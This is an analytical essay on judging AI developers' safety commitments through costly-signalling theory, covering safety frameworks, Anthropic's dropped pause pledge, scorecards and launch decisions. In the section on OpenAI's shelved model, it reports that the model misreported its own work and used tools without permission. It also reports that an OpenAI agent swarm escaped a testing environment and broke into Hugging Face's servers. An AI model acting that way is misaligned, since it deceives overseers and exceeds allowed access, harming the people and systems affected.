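| Reducible costs | Now | The sender can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

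*Tying hands* depends on somebody noticing a broken promise and punishing it. If a developer would lose 50 when caught skipping a promised test, but has only a 30% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is 15. It will break the promise whenever it stands to gain more than that. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on states and finds some evidence that leaders are penalized for backing down, but less evidence that the penalty is usually large enough to keep them from doing so. In the paper's model, when the penalty is too small, senders who would back down make the same threats as those who would not.

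*Sunk costs* show only that the developer was willing to spend the money. A company that has built an expensive testing facility can still ignore its results, and having paid for the facility doesn't reduce the temptation to do so. The expense may also be small for a rich company.

With *instalment costs*, unlike sunk costs, the observer must guess whether the sender will keep paying. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A developer that has promised five years of chip accounting may stop after one. The possibility of stopping makes the original promise less convincing, but if the developer does stop, observers can notice that something has changed.

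*Reducible costs* make it easier for the sender to do what it has said it will do. Quek's examples include bomb shelters, which cost money immediately but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war, and so make its threat to fight more believable. Similarly, a developer that has paid for interpretability research may be able to test later models more cheaply, and so has less to gain from skipping the tests. But if the research also improves the developer's products, a reckless developer might pay for it too.

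Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. If a developer opens a testing centre, construction is a sunk cost and salaries are instalment costs. Promising to publish the results ties the developer's hands, and any savings on future tests make part of the cost reducible. Quek thinks such combinations may help explain Jervis's puzzle. Kennedy's 1961 measures included a civil defence programme, which did little for the army but would have reduced the cost of a war to the United States.

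To find out how people judge each kind of cost, Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
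|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At the lower cost, only reducible costs made a threat more believable than a free signal did. The other three types of signal were rated slightly less believable than the free one, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Even the most expensive instalment signal was not clearly more believable than the free one. If observers of AI developers react in the same way, a developer that makes a small sacrifice for safety may gain no trust from it.

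The experiment measured what people believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe. Participants learned how much the signal cost the country, but not whether it would have cost an irresolute country more. They still trusted a sender more when it had sunk a large cost, although the theory gives little reason to do so without that comparison. People judging AI developers may make the same mistake when a company announces a very large safety budget.

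Penalties that depend on a developer's later conduct can be useful to an observer even when they reveal nothing about the developer's character. If skipping a promised test would lose a developer more than it could gain, careful and reckless developers will both make the promise and keep it. The observer can't tell them apart but can predict that both will run the test, which is usually what the observer needs to know. The prediction no longer holds if the penalty disappears.

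Sawada and colleagues suggest a way for a state to signal its resolve with little sacrifice. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the state binds itself, by law or through an automated system, to a rule that sets which public action it will take for each level of concern. Because it can't choose a misleading action later, observers only need to be able to tell the actions apart, and a very small sacrifice is enough for that. Sometimes the best rule requires the state to make the sacrifice when it cares little and do nothing when it cares a lot.

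An AI developer could similarly commit, before testing a model, to call in outside reviewers whenever a result crosses a set line. Outsiders could then infer from the absence of a review that no result had crossed the line, but only if they could check that the developer was following the rule. Such a rule is better suited to revealing test results than the developer's character, because a developer that already knows it is reckless can refuse to adopt it.

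### When the stakes grow or the developer changes

The argument so far has assumed that both types benefit equally from being believed. But trust may be worth more to an actor that plans to abuse it, which can make a costly signal useless.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival in the extreme case where powerful AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. In their model, a state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. It sends a signal, and its adversary then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the state gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

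Let $c$ be what a state would lose in a war and $V$ what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting its advantage. A restrained state will sacrifice up to $c$ to be believed, because that is what it saves by avoiding the war. An aggressive state will sacrifice up to $c + V$, because it avoids the war and can then dominate its adversary. If $c$ is 40 and $V$ is 50, the limits are 40 and 90. The aggressive state would match any sacrifice the restrained state was willing to make, so sunk costs cannot distinguish the two. Patell and Guest show that instalment costs fail for the same reason.

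The delay example can break down in the same way. Suppose regulators inspect trusted developers less often, which lets a reckless one save 30 by skipping later tests. Its benefit from being believed then rises from 40 to 70, which is more than the 60 the delay costs it, so it delays too.

Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising, because they can change what the state will want to do later. If exploiting the advantage would trigger a penalty of at least $V$, even an aggressive state holds back, so the adversary is safe without knowing which type it faces. Patell and Guest find that these mechanisms can also separate the types, but only if the penalty is at least $V + c$ and the aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused.

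Patell and Guest's *power shift* problem is that present penalties may look small compared with future gains. A penalty of 60 deters a state that could gain 50, but not one that could gain 500. A state's present conduct also becomes a worse guide to its future conduct, because it may behave well only while others can punish it. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest suggest placing assets with a third party, which would keep them if the state broke its commitment, and increasing the amount as the state's economy grows.

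Their *type shift* problem is that the actor may change after sending an honest signal. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. Suppose the adversary is certain that the state is restrained now, but thinks it has a probability $p$ of turning aggressive later. If a war would cost the adversary $c$ and being exploited would cost it $V_B$, it refrains from war only if

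$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If war means a loss of 10 and exploitation a loss of 100, a chance of change above 10% makes war the better choice, however convincing the original signal was.

Patell and Guest write about states, and some of their pessimism doesn't apply to companies. A state with an overwhelming advantage might no longer fear punishment from anyone, but a company normally answers to courts and regulators that can fine it or stop it from selling a product. A company also usually gains far less from skipping a safety test than a state might gain from dominating its rivals, so it is easier to arrange a penalty that outweighs the gain. Tying hands should therefore work better for companies, as long as governments remain able and willing to enforce the penalty.

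A shift in power can still change how much a penalty matters. A fine of $100 million matters to a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but much less if the company expects its next model to bring in $50 billion. A penalty set as a share of revenue would keep pace with the company's growth, but the company might still accept it if it believed winning the race would leave it permanently ahead.

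Type shift may be an even bigger problem for companies than for states, since a company can replace its chief executive in a weekend or come to depend on new investors within a year. Anthropic, which CSET had used as an example of restraint, later weakened one of its main safety commitments as competition grew. The company's values may have changed, or the same values may have led to a different decision under more pressure. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says instead that the company had always fallen short on preventing harm and was dropping a "veneer of safety". An observer who saw only the original delay and the later change could not tell which explanation was right.

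Recent and repeated signals are the best protection against type shift. Patell and Guest make a similar point about diplomacy, where regular contact gives fresh evidence of a state's aims. Although instalment costs can't separate the types in their model, a developer that pays for outside audits every quarter gives observers more recent evidence than one that made a large donation to safety research three years ago.

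The amount of reassurance needed also depends on what the observer would do without it. An adversary in the model must choose between trust and a terrible war, so it may tolerate considerable doubt. A regulator can inspect a developer fairly cheaply. If an inspection costs 2 and would prevent a harm of 100, the regulator should inspect whenever it puts the chance of that harm above 2%, and few signals could lower its estimate that far. Rival companies may respond to doubt by cutting back their own testing, which is why Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, calls for more research on believable signals.

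### What moved beliefs in the Berlin Crisis

The theory describes what a calculating observer should believe. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested what real observers responded to, using more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. The Soviet Union was trying to push the United States and its allies out of West Berlin, and American officials had to judge whether it would use force. The usual theory predicts that private statements should influence them least, and that public statements should influence them at least as much as actions do, because a leader who backs down in public suffers for it.

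Katagiri and Min took private Soviet statements from 3,977 State Department documents, public ones from 10,715 translated broadcasts and press releases, and American officials' beliefs from 3,726 White House documents. They labelled about 1,900 short passages by hand, according to whether the Soviets expressed, or American officials perceived, a Soviet willingness to use force, and trained a statistical model to label the rest. They also identified 91 hostile actions from newspaper reports. These included the construction of the Berlin Wall, but 81 were delays of military convoys or transports.

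They then compared the weekly number of signals with the weekly number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5. In their main analysis of statements by senior officials, one extra hostile action eventually raised the number of documents by 12–15% of its average. A private threat raised it by 5–8%. A public threat raised it by 2–3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

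This ranking is uncertain. The estimate for senior officials' public statements is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the estimate for private statements, and the advantage of actions over private statements is also uncertain. The order is clearer in the analysis that includes statements by officials of every rank. Even there, part of the advantage of private statements may come from how information reached the government, since diplomats wrote cables specifically to inform Washington.

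Katagiri and Min attribute the weakness of public statements to noise. A leader speaking in public addresses supporters at home, allies and several foreign governments at once, so the statements are inconsistent. In their data, the level of hostility varied more across public statements than across private ones. They also cite the American nuclear alert of October 1973, which was meant to show resolve to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many decided that President Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

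The study has two limits as a guide to judging AI developers. It covers hostile signals between two governments in a single long crisis, while a developer is usually trying to reassure. Katagiri and Min also found that White House officials paid more attention to actions than to words, but did not test whether this made the officials' judgments of Soviet intentions more accurate.

Still, the problem of mixed audiences clearly applies to AI. When a chief executive gives an interview about safety, the audience includes customers, investors, regulators, possible recruits and rivals. The executive may warn that AI is dangerous out of sincere belief, to argue for regulation or to advertise how powerful the company's models are. An observer with only public signals should therefore change their estimate very little after a single interview. Ten similar interviews should get much less than ten times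 the weight of one, because the same communications team may have prepared the executive for all of them.

Statements to a narrower audience are more useful, especially if a false one carries a legal penalty. Sworn testimony and investor documents sometimes meet both conditions, and court cases can reveal private messages years later. Actions deserve more weight than any of these when careful and reckless developers would sacrifice different amounts by taking them.

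Some observers have private information about a developer, and their behaviour can be informative too. If a safety institute has tested a developer's models for a year and then asks for much stricter terms of access, it may have learned something the public doesn't know. But the institute could have changed its terms for every developer, so an outsider should check how it treats the others before drawing a conclusion about this one.

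## Reading a developer's written safety commitments

Most of what developers say publicly about safety is too vague for them to violate. Safety frameworks are the main exception, because they specify a level of capability and what the developer will do when a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

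A safety framework constrains a developer mainly through the developer's reputation, since the legal penalty for breaking it is less certain. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, but a developer can satisfy the law with one document and keep its more ambitious promises in another. Anthropic does this and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

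### Five things to look for

To judge how a developer would behave under pressure, a reader can skim most of its safety framework and concentrate on five points. The examples come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

**The trigger** is what must happen before a commitment applies. OpenAI used two levels of capability: "High", where a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", where it could open new ones. Anthropic's most demanding trigger concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met, for example, if AI capabilities advance as far in one year as they normally would in two, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

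Such triggers leave a lot to judgement, because when a result is close to the threshold, the choice of method decides whether it counts as crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the private version of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

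**The required action** is usually clear from the verb. OpenAI had to have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It states that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are not hard commitments.

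**Who decides** matters because the evidence will often be ambiguous. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leaders, who made the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both arrangements leave the final decision to people who also answer for the company's commercial results.

**Who may waive a requirement** is often a separate question. Anthropic can justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If it relies heavily on that argument, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve the risk report.

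The rules for changing a safety policy can matter more than everything else in it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It could follow the policy and still drop a requirement on the same day it releases a model that would have failed that requirement.

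Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Observers can use its log of the changes to check whether requirements tend to loosen just as they are about to matter. According to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024, after finishing a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline, the company extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, leaving out all sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that the main danger at that level came from outsiders misusing the model, rather than from employees stealing it.

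Both explanations are reasonable, but a developer that merely found the rules inconvenient could have offered them too. Other changes tightened the rules. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also reduced the staff guaranteed to see a fully unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

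### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor clause makes a safeguard depend on what other developers do, so it is the closest thing to a direct answer about how a developer would respond to a reckless rival.

OpenAI's clause of April 2025 allowed it to loosen its own requirements. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" what it demanded of itself, on four conditions. It would

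- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had really changed,
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition to outsiders, because it makes a silent adjustment a clear breach. The other three are weaker than they look. OpenAI itself would judge whether the landscape had changed. The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals' safeguards get worse, because if a competitor's unprotected model already helps anyone who wants to build a weapon, a second such model adds little risk. The condition that a developer be more protective than its rival requires very few safeguards if the rival has almost none.

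Anthropic's clause, headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", instead deals mostly with when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. It sets out three such scenarios. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for speeding up AI research.

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
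- *All the competitors are careful.* It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their overall standard, and delay if necessary.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

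The clause never obliges Anthropic to wait in the case that worries people most about an AI race, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because of the careless company. The third could still apply, but it doesn't require a delay.

That description also fits late 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that believes this can hardly have clear evidence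 that nobody else is close.

The second scenario is unlikely to apply even if most rivals are careful. If Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each of five rivals, its chance of obtaining it about all five is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Like any other observer, it has to judge its rivals largely from what they choose to reveal.

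When information is that scarce, a clause's default matters more than its conditions. Anthropic's earlier competitor clause worked like OpenAI's. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals failed to keep up. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

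| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the clause off | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, all rivals are careful, or one rival has a better safeguard |
| Effect | OpenAI may loosen its requirements | Anthropic might loosen its requirements | Anthropic must do more, and in the first two cases delay if needed |
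| If the evidence about rivals is unclear | Requirements stay | Requirements stay | No duty to delay |

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

The change of default was part of version 3.0, a larger rewrite of the policy that Anthropic issued on 24 February 2026. Until then, the company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop and wait if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever other developers were doing.

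Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably to cover a rival that was merely on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate the risk. All of this was in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle, but that many readers thought the pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

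Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model, became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a roadmap.

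In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. That made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness.
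- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged that its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on an argument about collective action. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it.

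Williams and Freund also set out much of the case against the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A real pause would also have been a believable warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk is too high and then justifies a release will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding any transparency in return. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

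The sharpest criticism came nine months later, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's supporting charges included the dropped pause commitments and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

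"Quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, though it fits some of the smaller changes better. The number and variety of the signatories also add less evidence than they seem to, because few signatories can have had inside knowledge of Anthropic and most were presumably judging the same public record. Still, it is striking that safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible agreed. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded the rival developer xAI.

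The replies to the critics partly appeal to realism. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to see it more favourably, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise Anthropic would not follow. They had already doubted that it would pause. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used its escape clause, it would have had to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

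*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published twelve days after the statement, defends Anthropic's broader strategy. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's good practices put pressure on others to copy them, and denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

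That last assurance has no trigger, test or named decision-maker, so it is much weaker evidence than even the old pledge. Similarly, Anthropic added a sentence in April 2026 to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, a freedom every company has.

### A change of character, of circumstances or of candour

Anthropic may have dropped the pledge because it now cares less about safety, because its situation changed, or because it decided to be more honest about what it would have done anyway.

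The timing suggests that Anthropic changed its commitments in response to circumstances, though not quite the ones it emphasised. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". But the old requirements had come closer to taking effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, so it hadn't simply avoided the subject.

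A promise is easy to keep while the event that triggers it is years away. When a developer drops a promise as the event approaches, the promise has certainly become harder to keep, but the developer's values may not have changed.

The old escape clause supports the explanation that Anthropic has become more candid about what it was already willing to do. Since October 2024, the text had allowed the company to do roughly what it now openly says it might do. This explanation doesn't necessarily favour Anthropic, because Heidy Khlaaf's charge that the company had only ever had a "veneer of safety" also implies that its disposition stayed the same and the wording changed to match. Her view and the sympathetic one differ mainly over whether the original wording was an honest mistake.

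The rewrite is therefore fairly weak evidence about character. Suppose 40% of careful developers in Anthropic's position would have dropped the pledge because they feared losing influence to careless rivals, and 70% of reckless developers would also have dropped it. An observer who began with a 30% probability that the company was reckless should raise it to 43%. These figures are guesses, and anyone who finds the collective action argument unconvincing would lower the 40% and raise the probability of recklessness further.

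The change matters more for predicting conduct. While the pledge stood, even a reckless company had something to lose by breaking it, and that penalty is now mostly gone. How far a forecast should move depends on how closely the observer had read the old text. Someone who took the pledge at face value might have given Anthropic a 70% chance of pausing if its safeguards were not ready and a rival was close, while someone who knew about the footnote might have said 25%. If both now say 15%, the first forecast has fallen by 55 percentage points and the second by only 10.

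Anthropic's behavior when no text obliges it to wait is better evidence of its disposition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports one such case from November 2026, when the company delayed training its next models by at least six weeks to improve their security and alignment. The competitor clause does not appear to have required the delay.

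### What scorecards measure

Few people have time to compare nine versions of a policy, so many rely on organisations that grade developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes one of the best known scorecards, the AI Safety Index, twice a year. In the Summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reported that the industry did badly at preparing for "existential" threats. That same week, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies had backed away from some safety protocols.

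Four months later, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. This is consistent with the Index, which ranks companies against each other, whereas the statement compares one company with what its signatories think safety requires. A critic who had praised and attacked the company in the same post argued similarly in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a developer can be the best available and still fall short. Somebody choosing which developer to buy from needs the ranking, but deciding whether a rival would cut corners under pressure requires an absolute judgement, which a first-place ranking doesn't provide.

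Scorecards also tend to reward disclosure, since outside graders can only grade what they can see. If company A follows eight of ten good practices but publishes evidence of only four, it will score lower than company B, which follows five and publishes evidence of all five. A missing document might mean that a developer skipped a test, or that it ran the test but didn't publish the results. Published evidence can also mislead if the tests behind it were poor.

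This bias could distort judgments of the February rewrite, in which Anthropic gave up a promise about its conduct and offered more reporting instead. A scorecard that gives marks for risk reports and published goals could rate the company higher after the rewrite, even if it had become more likely to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund welcome the new reports but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

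Anthropic's record on those goals is good so far. It reported completing two in April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished another in October, nearly three months early. That goal was to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and the system had to match the combined efforts of outsiders competing for rewards. These are real achievements if the reports are accurate, but Anthropic chose goals it considered achievable, and none required it to let a competitor get ahead.

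Outsiders with access to private documents can catch things that a scorecard would miss. METR's reviewers, who read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, thought the public version understated how much AI research had sped up. A grader working from the public version could have given Anthropic full marks for publishing it. Anthropic's policy requires outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. It also requires a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may stay private. The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

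## Reading what a developer does when safety is expensive

Many measures that make an AI model safer also make it easier to sell. Business customers don't want a model that leaks their files, so even a reckless developer will fix a leak. Careful and reckless developers act differently when the safer choice would put them at a disadvantage, as when a model does badly on a safety test a week before launch. Their decisions in these cases are the best public evidence about them because they most resemble the decisions the observer wants to predict.

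Outsiders see few of the decisions developers make when safety is expensive, and the ones they see are not a fair sample. A company that delays a launch for safety can announce the delay and take credit for it, while one that skips a test has no reason to tell anybody. Some restraint also goes unseen, because a company can postpone a launch without anyone noticing if it never published the date.

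### Five steps for reading one decision

1. Date the pressure. Record what rivals, investors and governments were doing in the weeks before the decision, and what the developer had already planned.
2. Name the choice, including the realistic alternative. "Took safety seriously" is too vague, but "cancelled an October launch when it could have released the model with restrictions" is something that people can check.
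3. Estimate the cost, after subtracting whatever the developer gained.
4. List the other explanations, both innocent and self-serving. A company may delay a model because of a bug, or because it is short of chips and would like some good publicity.
5. Look for the same choice made by others. If every developer in a similar position did the same thing, the position probably explains it. If only one did, its character is a likelier explanation.

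It is hard to estimate how much a developer loses through restraint, because restraint can also bring rewards. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. If so, a restraint that loses sales may partly make up for the loss by helping the developer recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to show they would fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate its value.

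### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave two reasons (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

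OpenAI was under pressure both to keep improving its models and to slow down. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic both needed steadily better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. But in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress were demanding action, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed sixteen days earlier that the industry should slow down.

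The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models only the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, so its customers already had new models. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to that month's *AI #195* by Mowshowitz, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an improvement. OpenAI also had to admit that its newest model deceived people, which few companies would want to publicise.

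There is also a good commercial explanation. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and a second incident like the one in July could have been ruinous, so safety and commercial advantage did not conflict very much. It also matters whether OpenAI stopped using the model internally, because a developer that withholds a model from customers but lets it help build the next one keeps much of the competitive benefit and some of the danger. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", which at least acknowledges the problem.

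Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Its rarity makes it more informative, though other companies may have dropped models without telling anyone. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch in September 2026, but much weaker evidence that they could do so if a rival were ahead and no replacement were nearly ready.

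### Launches without a safety report

In the spring and summer of 2025, three companies launched important models without the safety reports that normally accompany them.

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short report about three weeks later. It had called the launch "experimental", as TechCrunch reported that April in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*.
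- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate report because this was not a frontier model. TechCrunch covered that decision in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a report in August.

Three rivals did much the same thing within four months, so a hurried market and a weak custom of publishing reports probably explain much of it. Anthropic still published a long report with Claude Opus 4 in May, so the market didn't make reporting impossible. A missing report doesn't prove that the developer skipped testing, and Google said it had tested its model.

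Google and OpenAI each put its model in a category to which, it said, the practice of publishing reports did not yet apply. Neither rejected the practice itself. A developer that chooses its own categories can do this whenever it is in a hurry, so forecasters predicting missing reports should define a release by who can use the model, regardless of what the developer calls it.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. They worked for rivals and so had an interest in criticising xAI, but anyone could check that it had not published a report.

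Two months after the Gemini lapse, Google showed some restraint. On 20 May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons for longer, and said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice. Only selected testers got access at first. Paying subscribers waited just over ten weeks, until 1 August, and xAI launched Grok 4 in the meantime. But Deep Think also used a great deal of computing power, so Google may have delayed it to make it cheaper to run. An observer who labelled Google careless in April, or careful in May, would have been relying on one decision about one product.

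### Anthropic's contract and its letter to Congress

Anthropic's conduct is mixed as well. Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract. The company wanted a written promise that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Anthropic did not give way.

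The $200 million contract was small compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Huxiu puts at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $60 billion by September 2026. It was about 2% of revenue at the earlier date and 0.3% at the later one. The threatened designation was more serious because it could drive away other customers. The Pentagon carried out the threat, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, as The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Anthropic presumably gained some goodwill among employees and customers who dislike military uses of AI, but it could hardly have counted on that to cover the loss.

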